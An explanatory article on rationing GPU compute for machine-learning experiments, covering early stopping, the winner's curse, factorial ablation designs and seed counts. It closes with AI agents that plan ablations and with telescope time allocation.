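Running all five versions takes 1,701 units, about four times as much as the harshest alone, but the team does not have to rely on one guess. When Li and colleagues tuned a small network that reads handwritten digits, the second-harshest version did best, and Hyperband nearly matched it. On three other image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as trying settings at random. But the harshest version alone beat Hyperband on two of the three, so a team with good evidence that early results are reliable should stop weak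 candidates aggressively.

Hyperband draws new random candidates for each version, while the invented team has a fixed list. The team could still hedge by dividing its list. Suppose it immediately gives 140 GPU-hours each to eight proposals that it expects to start slowly, and puts the other 56 through the three rounds. The total is 4,480 GPU-hours, 640 more than before.

### When the early ranking is wrong

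Successive halving and Hyperband both rely on early rankings to predict later ones. They can fail on candidates like method B from the previous section, which overtakes method A only after about 290 GPU-hours. If most of the 64 candidates resembled A, B would be eliminated in the first round. B would also lose if the team trained every candidate equally, because it would still be 0.026 behind at 60 GPU-hours. To keep B on merit, the team would have to train all 64 candidates for about 290 GPU-hours each before the first cut. That would take 18,560 GPU-hours, nearly twice the team's budget.

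*Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) compared twelve recipes for very small language models on two different machines, in stages lasting from 2 minutes to 12 hours. The recipe that won all four comparisons at 12 hours had ranked ninth after 5 minutes, averaged over the machines, and the eventual runner-up had ranked tenth. Dropping the bottom half at 5 minutes would have removed both. They stayed in because Chavarro Polania made no cut that early and later promoted both because they had been named in advance as comparison recipes. The leader in the repeated 10-minute tests finished third.

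Chance explains some of this, since each stage used new seeds, but model size probably explains more. The winner was the largest of the three finalists, and a smaller model gets through more text in 5 minutes. Large models are likely to look bad early when every candidate gets the same running time.

The learning-rate schedule can also make early comparisons misleading. Many teams use a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly until the planned end of training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains that the planned end affects every step. Halfway through a 40-hour run, the rate is still midway between its highest and lowest values, whereas a finished 20-hour run has reached the lowest, so the two are not equivalent. Wen and colleagues found that optimizer rankings can change as the rate falls. One remedy is to hold the rate constant and, whenever a comparison is due, branch off a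 short copy of each run in which the rate drops. The candidates that are kept then continue from their constant-rate runs.

The reliability of partial runs varies even within one family of models. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) tested many settings for direct preference optimization on models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In this late training stage, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After 30 percent of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smallest models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. Early stopping was therefore least reliable for the largest model, where it would save the most compute. At 4 billion parameters, though, a partial run picked the best settings in the group, while the best settings from the 1.7-billion-parameter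 model were the worst.

Mahadik and colleagues also found that validation loss was a poor predictor of the finished model's benchmark scores. At 0.6 billion parameters, the settings with the lowest final loss did worst on the chat tests. A halving rule based on loss would have kept the wrong candidates no matter how late the cuts were made.

### Predicting the rest of the curve

A team can rank candidates by their predicted final loss instead of their current loss. *HAMLET* (2020) describes two early approaches. One fits a range of possible curves to the first part of a run and stops the run if its prospects are poor. The other, called freeze-thaw, pauses runs and uses predictions to decide which to resume. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) gives a rule that discards a candidate only if its predicted probability of finishing behind the best result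 so far exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 95 percent, each discard has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being a mistake, provided the predicted probabilities are accurate.

These methods need a reasonable guess about the shape of the curve. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found a way to get it for language models from a small model. If $L(t)$ is the loss after $t$ of $T$ steps, they divide the whole curve by its final value:

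$$\ell(t/T)=\frac{L(t)}{L(T)}$$

The resulting curves nearly coincide across model sizes if the runs have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same fraction of the run over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates. A team can therefore train a small model to the end, read off $\ell$, train the large model part of the way, and estimate the large model's final loss as $L(t)/\ell(t/T)$. Bergsma and colleagues align a stretch of the curve because a single point would be noisy.

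Suppose two candidates have losses of 2.80 and 2.84 after 30 percent of training. If the small models' losses at that stage were 1.12 and 1.15 times their final values, the predicted final losses are 2.50 and 2.47, so the candidate that is behind should finish with the lower loss.

In Bergsma and colleagues' tests on weight decay, choosing the setting with the lowest predicted final loss came very close to the best setting after 30 percent of training at 1.7 billion parameters and after 10 percent at 3.3 billion. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss so far failed at 1.7 billion. This evidence doesn't cover everything the team needs, since a new architecture or dataset may change the shape of the loss curve only at large sizes.

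Reinforcement learning runs, in which a model trains on rewards for its own answers, are harder to predict early. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to these runs but leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours to keep the fits stable. The invented team's full-size runs would end before that point.

### Writing the stopping rules before launch

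Chavarro Polania wrote down the conditions for each stage before starting it. To count as equivalent to the reference recipe, the runner-up had to come within 0.010 bits per byte of it in all four 12-hour comparisons. It trailed by as much as 0.023 and failed. Its average gap was 0.0193, so someone who favored it could easily have argued, after seeing the results, for a rule that allowed an average gap of 0.020. The whole study took 169 GPU-hours, whereas 12-hour runs of all nine recipes from the repeated 10-minute test would alone have taken 432.

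The hypothetical team's rules should state which score it will use, when it will compare candidates, and how many it will keep. They should also separate weak results from technical failures. A run that crashed because of a bug should be repeated, but instability caused by the proposed change counts as a result against that change. The rules should also list the candidates protected from early stopping, such as the baseline and any suspected slow starters.

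The team could set a cutoff based on the value of further testing instead of keeping a fixed share of candidates. If a change reads about −1,700 after the 20-hour test, another 40 GPU-hours of testing it are worth 40 GPU-hours of production savings, so the team should stop if the reading is lower. If other experiments save five production hours per research hour, the cutoff rises to about zero. A very high reading is also a reason to stop, since more evidence is unlikely to reverse the decision to adopt the change.

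To learn how often its stopping rules are wrong, the team can pick two first-round losers at random and run each to a total of 140 GPU-hours, the same as the finalists. This uses another 240 GPU-hours. The team will learn little from two runs, but the record becomes useful after several projects.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the highest of many noisy readings favors candidates that had lucky errors. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for its size. If true effects have standard deviation $s$ and independent test errors have standard deviation $t$, the best of $n$ readings overstates the true effect on average by

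$$\frac{t^2}{s^2+t^2}\;\kappa_n\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$$

Here $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve: 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The fraction is the share of the spread in readings that comes from error. With the invented team's numbers, in GPU-hours saved:

| Test | Winner's reading | Its true saving, on average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GPU-hours for all 64 | 5,600 | 2,300 | 3,300 |
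| 60 GPU-hours for all 64 | 4,400 | 3,050 | 1,350 |
| Three rounds of halving | 4,000 | 3,400 | 600 |

The test that uses the least compute gives the highest winning score, even though its winner is less valuable than those the other tests select. Pulling each score toward the prior, as in the earlier value calculation, corrects the overstatement if the prior is right. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a statistical correction that also needs no new run.

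A fresh run with a new seed is simpler and depends on fewer assumptions. The team didn't use its result to choose the candidate, so on average it doesn't overstate the candidate's score. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a system that detects faked medical images, the best single result was 87.0, and two repeats scored 76.5 and 74.5. The paper reports the average of all three, 79.3, which still includes the lucky 87.0. The two fresh results average 75.5, about four points below the control.

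A single fresh test removes the average bias in a winner's estimated gain, but the estimate is still noisy. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. With only 16 test questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better final instructions, so correcting the estimate doesn't necessarily improve the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the related point that the loss from choosing badly depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on its estimate. The size of the estimate matters when the team compares the winner with the baseline or decides whether a gain justifies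 the resources it requires.

The invented team's readings for the eight survivors would add up to about 20,000 GPU-hours, while the true total would be about 16,500. The four full-size runs of the combined recipe and the baseline provide the fresh check. They take 4,000 of the remaining 6,160 GPU-hours, which leaves 2,160 for finding out how the survivors work together.

### Waiting for results or running everything at once

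Stopping weak candidates early saves compute but can take longer, because the team has to finish one round before starting the next. Suppose the team has 64 processors. With one processor per candidate, the three rounds take 20, 40 and 80 hours, and half the processors are idle in the second round and three quarters in the third. If the team instead uses two processors per candidate in the second round and four in the third, each round takes 20 hours. The total falls from 140 hours to 60, the same as when dividing the compute evenly among all the candidates, provided the runs lose no efficiency when split.

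Slow or crashed jobs add to the wait, since a round can't end until the last result arrives. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) removed this wait in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* with a method called ASHA. Whenever a processor becomes free, ASHA promotes a candidate in the top share of the results so far, or starts a new one if there is none to promote. With nine processors and three rounds that each keep a third, it can finish a fully trained candidate in 13/9 of the time of one full run, while successive halving on a single processor takes three times as long as one full run. ASHA promotes some candidates wrongly, because early leaders may not stay in the top share. Li and colleagues put the number of wrong promotions at roughly the square root of the number of candidates, or about eight for a first round of 64.

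At the other extreme, the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) runs one experiment at a time. Its designers accepted the delay so that each result would have a clear cause and could inform the next idea. This suits tracking down a fault, where each test depends on the result of the last. But learning between runs also requires enough runs. In Mahadik and colleagues' simulations, methods that adapt to earlier results often beat random choice when the budget was large, but not when it covered only about two full runs, because the budget usually ran out before the methods could begin to adapt.

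The invented team gains nothing by running the first round one test at a time, because all 64 proposals already exist. Between rounds, it should take time to read the results, since a pattern among the survivors may suggest a better candidate. It needs other jobs to run during that time, because leaving 64 processors idle for a day wastes 1,536 GPU-hours, more than a whole round uses.

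## Testing several changes together: ablation and factorial designs

The invented team now has 6,160 GPU-hours left and eight changes that each appear to beat the baseline when tested alone. The production run will combine all eight, but the team has not trained a model with any two of them together. Two changes may fix the same weakness, so the second adds nothing, or one may disrupt a setting that another depends on. Statisticians say that two changes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

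### What one change at a time leaves out

Most machine-learning ablations change one component per run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the usual patterns: removing a component from the full recipe (leave-one-out), adding one to the baseline (add-one-in), or replacing one with a simpler version. Leave-one-out is probably the most common, according to *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers* (2021), which also notes that one-factor analysis can't detect interactions.

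Hugging Face makes "change one thing at a time" a rule, because if several things change and the model improves, nobody knows which one was responsible. It advises adding each successful change to the baseline before testing the next one.

Changing one thing at a time makes it clear what caused a result, but the result depends on the starting recipe. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 2.540, change A alone lowers it to 2.510, change B alone lowers it to 2.520, and the two together give 2.510. Adding B to the baseline (add-one-in) improves the loss by 0.020. Removing B from the recipe with both changes (leave-one-out) leaves the loss at 2.510, so B appears to contribute nothing. If A and B overlapped completely, each would look useless under leave-one-out, and a team that then removed both would lose the whole gain.

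Adding each successful change to the baseline before testing the next avoids counting the same gain twice, but the final recipe can depend on the order of the tests. A team will drop B if it tests A first, but keep both if it tests B first. In either order, it would miss two changes that help only in combination, because each would fail its own test.

### All combinations of three changes

In a two-level factorial design, each change is either on or off, and the team runs every combination. The table adds a change C, which has no effect, and leaves out seed noise to keep the arithmetic simple. A plus sign means the change is on. The A×B column is the product of the signs of A and B, so it is positive when both are on or both are off.

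| Run | A | B | C | A×B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | 2.540 |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | 2.510 |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | 2.520 |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | 2.510 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | 2.540 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | 2.510 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | 2.520 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | 2.510 |

The main effect of a change is the average loss of the runs with a plus in its column, minus the average loss of the runs with a minus:

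$$A:\ 2.510-2.530=-0.020\qquad B:\ 2.515-2.525=-0.010\qquad C:\ 2.520-2.520=0$$

The same subtraction on the A×B column gives the interaction:

$$A\times B:\ 2.525-2.515=+0.010$$

A lowers the loss by 0.030 when B is off and by 0.010 when B is on. Its main effect is the average of the two, and the interaction is half the difference between them. The interaction is positive, which means that the gains overlap. B has a favorable main effect, yet A alone does as well as A and B together. The team should therefore compare the predicted losses of whole recipes instead of adopting every change with a favorable main effect.

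The estimate of each effect uses all eight runs. It is the difference between two averages of four runs, so if one run has variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate has variance $\sigma^2/2$. To match that by testing one change at a time, the team would need four baseline runs and four runs with each of the three changes, or sixteen in all.

### Half the runs, and what the team can no longer tell apart

Now suppose the team can afford only runs 1, 4, 6 and 7. Each change is still on in two runs and off in two, so the team can calculate all three main effects. A and B come out as before, but C does not:

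$$C:\ \frac{2.510+2.520}{2}-\frac{2.540+2.510}{2}=-0.010$$

C now appears to lower the loss, even though it has no effect. In these four runs, the sign of C is always opposite to that of A×B, so the overlap between A and B looks like a benefit of C. Statisticians call this aliasing, which means that two effects are estimated from the same comparison and the data can't separate them. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an extreme case, a chemistry experiment in which every hot run uses 1 percent catalyst and every cooler run uses 1.5 percent. Repeating the four runs with new seeds would reduce the noise but not remove the aliasing.

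The other four runs would remove it. In that half of the table, C appears to raise the loss by 0.010, so the average over both halves is zero. Adding a second set of runs with every sign reversed is called a foldover. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) explains that this removes the bias that pairwise interactions cause in main effects.

A design's resolution, written as a Roman numeral, describes how serious its aliasing is. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs* (Box and Hunter, 1961) sets out the classic theory of these partial designs, called fractional factorials.

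| Resolution | A main effect may be mixed with | A pairwise interaction may be mixed with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Pairwise interactions | Main effects | 3 changes in 4 runs |
| IV | Three-way interactions | Other pairwise interactions | 8 changes in 16 runs |
| V | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions | 5 changes in 16 runs |

Fractional factorial designs work well if most of the effects they mix together are close to zero. ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* calls this the sparsity of effects principle. A full factorial with eight changes takes 256 runs and measures 8 main effects, 28 pairwise interactions and 219 interactions among three or more changes. Those 219 are usually negligible. *Comparing Simulated Emission from Molecular Clouds Using Experimental Design* (2014), an astrophysics study with four factors, found that half the runs gave significant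 effects with the same signs and relative sizes as the full set, though with weaker statistical significance.

### Five changes to a real language model

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five published improvements on a 51-million-parameter model trained on about 300 million tokens. It used a resolution V design, running 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each.

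| Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (each token uses a few of many small subnetworks) | −0.098 |
| Muon instead of AdamW | −0.051 |
| A cheaper memory mechanism in place of six of the eight attention layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| A gate on the attention output, with narrower layers elsewhere to pay for it | +0.002 |

The gate is the best example of why this kind of design is useful. Adding it alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019, about five times the seed noise. More seeds would probably have confirmed the gain, and a team testing one change at a time would have adopted the gate. But it gave no useful improvement when averaged over recipes that contained the other changes. Sengupta can't say which of those changes removes the benefit.

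The large gains were mostly additive. The biggest interactions were about 0.012, so turning on one change altered the benefit of another by about 0.024, more than the average gain from extra normalization. The recipe with all five changes had the lowest loss of the sixteen, but the study didn't test the recipe with everything except the gate, so we can't tell whether adding the gate to the other four changes helps. The mixture-of-experts model had three times as many total parameters, which may explain part of its advantage.

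### Eight changes in sixteen runs

The invented team wants runs of 160 GPU-hours each. At that size, all 256 combinations would take 40,960 GPU-hours, about four times its original budget. A resolution IV design needs only 16 runs. With the eight survivors labeled A to H (these are new labels, unrelated to the three changes above), the team builds it like this:

1. List all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D.
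2. Turn E on when an odd number of B, C and D are on.
3. Turn F on when an odd number of A, C and D are on.
4. Turn G on when an odd number of A, B and C are on.
5. Turn H on when an odd number of A, B and D are on.

The resulting sixteen runs are the baseline, the recipe with all eight changes, and fourteen recipes with four changes each: ABCG, ABDH, ABEF, ACDF, ACEH, ADEG, AFGH, BCDE, BCFH, BDFG, BEGH, CDGH, CEFG and DEFH. Each change is on in eight runs and off in eight, so the variance of each estimated main effect is $\sigma^2/8+\sigma^2/8=\sigma^2/4$. One-at-a-time testing needs eight baseline runs and eight runs with each change to match that variance.

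| Plan | Runs | GPU-hours | Variance of each main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and each change once | 9 | 1,440 | $2\sigma^2$ |
| Plackett-Burman design | 12 | 1,920 | $\sigma^2/3$ |
| Resolution IV fraction | 16 | 2,560 | $\sigma^2/4$ |
| One at a time, 12 baseline runs and 6 with each change | 60 | 9,600 | $\sigma^2/4$ |
| One at a time, 8 runs of everything | 72 | 11,520 | $\sigma^2/4$ |
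| Full factorial | 256 | 40,960 | $\sigma^2/64$ |

The 60-run plan is a fairer benchmark than the 72-run plan because every comparison uses the baseline, which makes extra baseline runs worthwhile. It still takes nearly four times as much compute as the fractional factorial design, and it measures each change only with the other changes absent.

Plackett-Burman designs, which date from 1946, use a multiple of four runs, and pyDOE's *Plackett-Burman Designs* notes that 12 runs can cover up to 11 factors. However, each main-effect estimate also includes parts of many pairwise interactions. Box's *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?* argues that the designs are valuable anyway. JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs* explains that this is partly because the runs often form a full factorial in the remaining factors once the experimenter drops those that don't matter. The invented team expects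 all eight surviving factors to matter and wants to know how they combine, so it uses the resolution IV design, which takes 640 more GPU-hours.

A design of this kind could have screened all 64 original proposals. A 68-run Plackett-Burman design at 20 GPU-hours a run takes 1,360 GPU-hours, slightly more than testing each proposal once, and would reduce the error of each estimate from 2,000 GPU-hours to about 490. But each run would contain about half the proposals, most of them harmful, and one proposal that crashes training would ruin half the runs. Interactions among the 2,016 pairs of proposals could also distort the estimates. If these were randomly positive and negative, with a typical size of only 350 GPU-hours, they would bring the error back to 2,000.

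The 16 runs use 400 GPU-hours more than the team had set aside for them after reserving enough for four full-size confirmation runs. The remaining 3,600 GPU-hours are enough for only three confirmation runs, so the team drops one.

### What the team does with the result

The design is worth 2,560 GPU-hours only because the savings may not add up. If they do, the team has little reason to test again, because it already expects every survivor to help. By the earlier value formula, the sixteen runs would then improve those eight decisions by fewer than 20 GPU-hours in total.

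The team can therefore start with two of the 16 runs, the baseline and the recipe with all eight changes. Based on their individual tests, the eight changes should together save about 16,500 GPU-hours of production. If the combined recipe comes close to that, the team could skip the other 14 runs, though it might miss a harmful interaction that is offset by a helpful one. If the recipe saves only 10,500 GPU-hours, the team runs the other 14.

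If the error keeps shrinking with compute as before, a 160-hour run has an error equivalent to about 700 GPU-hours of savings, and each main effect has an error of about 350. The main effects of six changes match their earlier estimates. E and F each saved about 2,000 GPU-hours alone but now lose about 1,000 on average. The contrast for their interaction, which is a difference between two averages, is −3,000. That contrast also includes the interactions of A with B, C with G, and D with H. But a clash between A and B, for example, would have lowered their main effects, which still match the solo tests, so the clash is probably between E and F.

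To check, the team trains the full recipe without E, then without F, and repeats the better of the two runs. These three runs take 480 GPU-hours. Dropping either change gives up its saving of 2,000 GPU-hours but removes a penalty of 6,000, so the remaining seven changes should save about 14,500. This net gain of 4,000 GPU-hours in production is somewhat larger than the 3,040 used by the fractional design and its follow-up runs.

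A full foldover, which reverses every sign, would reproduce the same sixteen recipes in this design. Reversing the signs for just one change would separate that change's interactions from the other interactions. Li and Lin (2003), in *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, work out which signs to reverse in designs of 16 and 32 runs. Either foldover would take another 2,560 GPU-hours, so a few chosen runs would be a better option for the team.

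The three full-size runs, two of the chosen recipe and one of the baseline, then take 3,000 of the remaining 3,120 GPU-hours. With seed noise of 0.0082, the expected difference of 0.018 in loss between the recipe's average and the baseline is about 1.8 times its standard deviation.

### How many seeds to run

The number of seeds each recipe needs depends on the square of the effect the team wants to detect. For a true difference $\Delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds,

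$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The approximation uses the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. In reinforcement learning, where *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per recipe, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 100. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to data or recipe that it tested. It would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect.

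Few papers come near these numbers. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most comparisons of models with up to 3.1 billion parameters, and reports that repeating runs with independent seeds is uncommon at that scale. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* ran most configurations once and used its extra seeds on the one its conclusions relied on most, which is a sensible way to ration repeats. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* lists ablations with a single seed and a single setting as a common failure.

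These seed counts are for proving a gain to a skeptic, and a team choosing a recipe can reasonably act on weaker evidence. A factorial design reaches the same seed counts with far fewer runs. In a design with $N$ runs, each change is on in half of them, so every change gets the equivalent of $N/2$ seeds. To detect a 5-point effect for each of eight changes, the reinforcement-learning team would need 32 runs, compared with 144 if it tested them one at a time.

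If each of the sixteen recipes runs only once, the team can't measure seed noise directly, because it uses all the data to estimate effects. A common shortcut, Lenth's method, assumes that most effects are zero and treats the spread of the estimated effects as noise. When Sengupta tried it, the estimated noise was 0.020, nearly six times the 0.0036 measured from repeated runs, because many of the effects were real. With that estimate, the effect of extra normalization would have looked like chance. The invented team should use the seed noise it measured when calibrating its small runs, adjusted for run size, or repeat a few of the sixteen recipes. If the noise at 160 GPU-hours were as high as 0.0082, each main effect would have an error of about 3,300 GPU-hours, more than a typical survivor saves, and the design would need many more runs.

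### Failed runs, incompatible changes and retuning

Every run contributes to every effect estimate, so one bad run affects all of them. With sixteen runs, a single loss that is 0.04 too high shifts each estimate by 0.005. Such runs do occur. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found that training was generally very consistent, with a few outliers. Suspiciously good runs are also worth checking. Sengupta traced one very low loss to a bug that let the model see the next token.

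The team's stopping rules already separate technical failures from instability that a change causes. In a factorial design, leaving out runs that diverged because of their recipe would make the changes responsible look better than they are. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave failed runs a score of zero. Loss has no natural worst value, so the invented team should first record which changes were on in the runs that diverged. If training fails in exactly the four runs that contain both E and F, the team has found the clash between them without calculating any effects.

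Components can also overlap, as in Ho and colleagues' test of four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. The aids were a search tool, a memory sheet, a file checker that the agent can call, and the same check run automatically before the agent can finish. The test used a resolution IV design with eight combinations of aids and three runs of each. The search tool lowered the average score by 0.037, while each of the other aids changed it by no more than 0.011. Because two of the aids perform the same check, the estimate for the callable checker partly reflects the automatic one. The agent scored highest, at 0.921, with the memory sheet and the callable checker together, but it scored 0.910 without any aids, a difference within the variation between runs.

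Some changes can't share a recipe. If two of the remaining changes are alternative data mixtures, the team can treat them as the two settings of one switch. With more options or many forbidden pairs, a computer can pick a good set of runs from a list of the permitted combinations. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used this method to choose 242 runs from 30,720 combinations of eight factors. The design required accepting more overlap between pairwise and three-way interactions than screening designs usually allow.

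Testing a numerical setting at only two levels can't show whether the best value lies between them. *Optimization of Actuarial Neural Networks with Response Surface Methodology* (2024) ran all 128 combinations of high and low values for seven settings and added four runs with every setting at its midpoint. A difference between the midpoint results and the average of the other 128 suggests that results don't change in a straight line between the low and high values.

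Removing a component can also make the remaining settings unsuitable. A learning rate that suits the full recipe may be too high without extra normalization, so an ablation at fixed settings can exaggerate what the normalization contributes. Sengupta chose one learning rate for each optimizer and didn't retune it for each architecture. Tuning all sixteen of the invented team's recipes over four learning rates would take 10,240 GPU-hours. The team could instead use one of the eight switches to set the learning rate high or low, in place of the weakest surviving change. A large interaction between a change and the learning rate would then be a sign that the learning rate needs retuning for that change.

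### When separate tests are better

A team should change one thing at a time when it is looking for a bug or checking that a software upgrade has no effect, because it needs to know exactly which change caused any problem. Separate tests also suit proposals that arrive weeks apart, effects large enough to see in one run, and changes so risky that a combined run would probably crash. They give a first result after two runs, whereas a team has to finish most of a factorial design before it can interpret any of it. Leave-one-out tests show directly whether a finished recipe can be simplified, as long as the team removes components one after another and retests each time.

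Experiments that measure different things can share a training run without a factorial design. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into a single run on 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments covered topics such as memorization, poisoned data and watermarks, and together altered 1.8 percent of the training data. Five repeated published experiments, and all five reproduced the original findings. Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested for interactions between the experiments by training existing models further on the experimental data, and found that the interactions were negligible. The method wouldn't work for the invented team's eight changes, because they all affect the same loss.

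### Ablations planned by AI systems

Research agents now plan ablations as well as run them. *NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that includes ablation studies in its experiment plan before it writes any code. In *AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language models designed ablations for named components of published methods, and experts rated the designs from 1 to 5. Designs from the best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for designs by human experts. An automated judge rated the two sets about equally, so a team can't rely on such a judge to filter its agents' proposals.

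*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) sets a harder task, in which the model must also decide what to ablate. For each of 83 papers, the model read the text up to the methods section and proposed five ablations. For each of 350 conference submissions, it read the whole paper and proposed two ablations to add. GPT-5.4, the best model in the updated results, found 45 percent of the ablations that authors had run or reviewers had asked for, and 33 percent of its proposals matched one of those ablations.

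Ten doctoral students did better on the first task, mainly because they chose fewer irrelevant tests. Their F1 score (a combination of those two percentages) was 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at finding a sensible replacement for it, and they often proposed varying a setting instead. Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 proposals by hand and found that 58 matched the paper and 7 more were valuable. The other 40 would have used compute for little benefit. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both benchmarks, so the students' lead may be smaller now.

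Both benchmarks take their reference answers from ordinary papers and reviews, so they reward the usual practice of ablating one component at a time and barely test whether a model can plan a factorial design. A team that wants its agents to look for interactions should therefore ask explicitly for a factorial design.

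## How telescopes, accelerators and supercomputers ration their time

So far the invented team has had 10,000 GPU-hours to itself. In a company with several teams, someone has to divide the machine among them, and their requests usually add up to far more than it can supply. Observatories have divided time on large telescopes under the same conditions for decades. They also keep records of every proposal and grade, so astronomers can check how well the committees choose.

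Observatories measure demand by oversubscription, the time requested divided by the time available. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) selects the observations for the Hubble and Webb space telescopes. For Hubble, Hamanowicz (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, counted requests for about 7.5 times the available orbits (one orbit of the Earth takes about 95 minutes). Demand for Webb is higher and growing fast. Its first yearly round drew 1,173 proposals, according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*, and its sixth, which closed on October 1, 2026, drew 3,639, according to the news listing beside STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. The table adds ALMA, an array of 66 radio antennas in Chile, from the Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026), and a new channel for short requests at the European Southern Observatory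 (ESO).

| Telescope and round | Requested | Available | Oversubscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble, Cycle 34 | 20,487 orbits | 2,700 orbits | 7.5 |
| Webb, Cycle 5 | 99,782 hours | 8,000 hours | 12.5 |
| Webb, Cycle 6 | 138,460 hours | 7,700 hours | 18 |
| ALMA, Cycle 13 | 37,474 hours | 4,300 hours | 8.7 |
| ESO, first Fast Track call | 1,970 hours | 460 hours | 4.3 |

### From the call to the schedule

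Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026), in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, describe Webb's fifth round from start to finish:

1. STScI published the call on August 1, 2025, and received 2,930 proposals. It disqualified 75, for faults such as extra pages or clues to the applicants' identity.
2. Staff sorted the other 2,855 by subject and size and assigned them to about 550 astronomers.
3. The reviewers graded the proposals separately.
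4. For all but the smallest requests, panels met in February 2026 to discuss and regrade the top 30 to 35 percent.
5. Each panel ranked its proposals, and STScI's director approved the final list. On March 13, five months after the deadline, 254 applicants (8.9 percent) learned that they had succeeded.
6. Engineers began checking the winning proposals for technical problems and for overlap with earlier observations.
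7. Observations started on July 1.

Under the current rules in STScI's *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated*, five experts grade each proposal on its importance within its own narrow field, its importance outside that field, and whether Webb suits the work and the plan is feasible. The final grade is the unweighted average of the three. Each panel accepts proposals in rank order until its pool of hours runs out. Reviewers must accept or reject the requested hours in full. If they could trim requests, applicants would learn to ask for more than they needed.

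STScI checks technical feasibility after ranking the proposals, and tells reviewers to assume that a proposal is feasible unless they have doubts. About one proposal in eleven succeeds, so this order spares engineers most of the checks. At the Inouye solar telescope in Hawaii, a technical committee removes infeasible proposals before the scientists see them, according to NSO's *Proposal Review and Selection*. Checking first makes more sense when many proposals have technical faults or the check is quick. An AI laboratory can automatically run a proposal's code for a few minutes, so it should check first.

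A high grade doesn't guarantee a place in the schedule. *Gender Systematics in Telescope Time Allocation at ESO* (2016) notes that two observations with the same grade can fare differently because they need different parts of the sky or different conditions. STScI lets some observations run past the end of their round, and about 20 percent of Webb's time in the current year goes to observations approved in earlier rounds. STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* explains that a larger stock of approved observations makes it easier to keep the telescope busy, but a smaller one finishes on time. STScI cut the hours on offer from 8,000 to 7,700 partly because of this trade-off.

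Some work can't wait for a yearly deadline. Astronomers can request time in advance to observe an event that may not happen, such as a nearby supernova. Because a sudden change of target upsets the schedule, STScI limits the number of disruptive interruptions across all panels, and it approved one in Webb's fifth round. The director can grant discretionary time for other urgent work, and STScI's *JWST Opportunities and Policies* lists the call for those proposals as always open.

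### Separate pools for large and small requests

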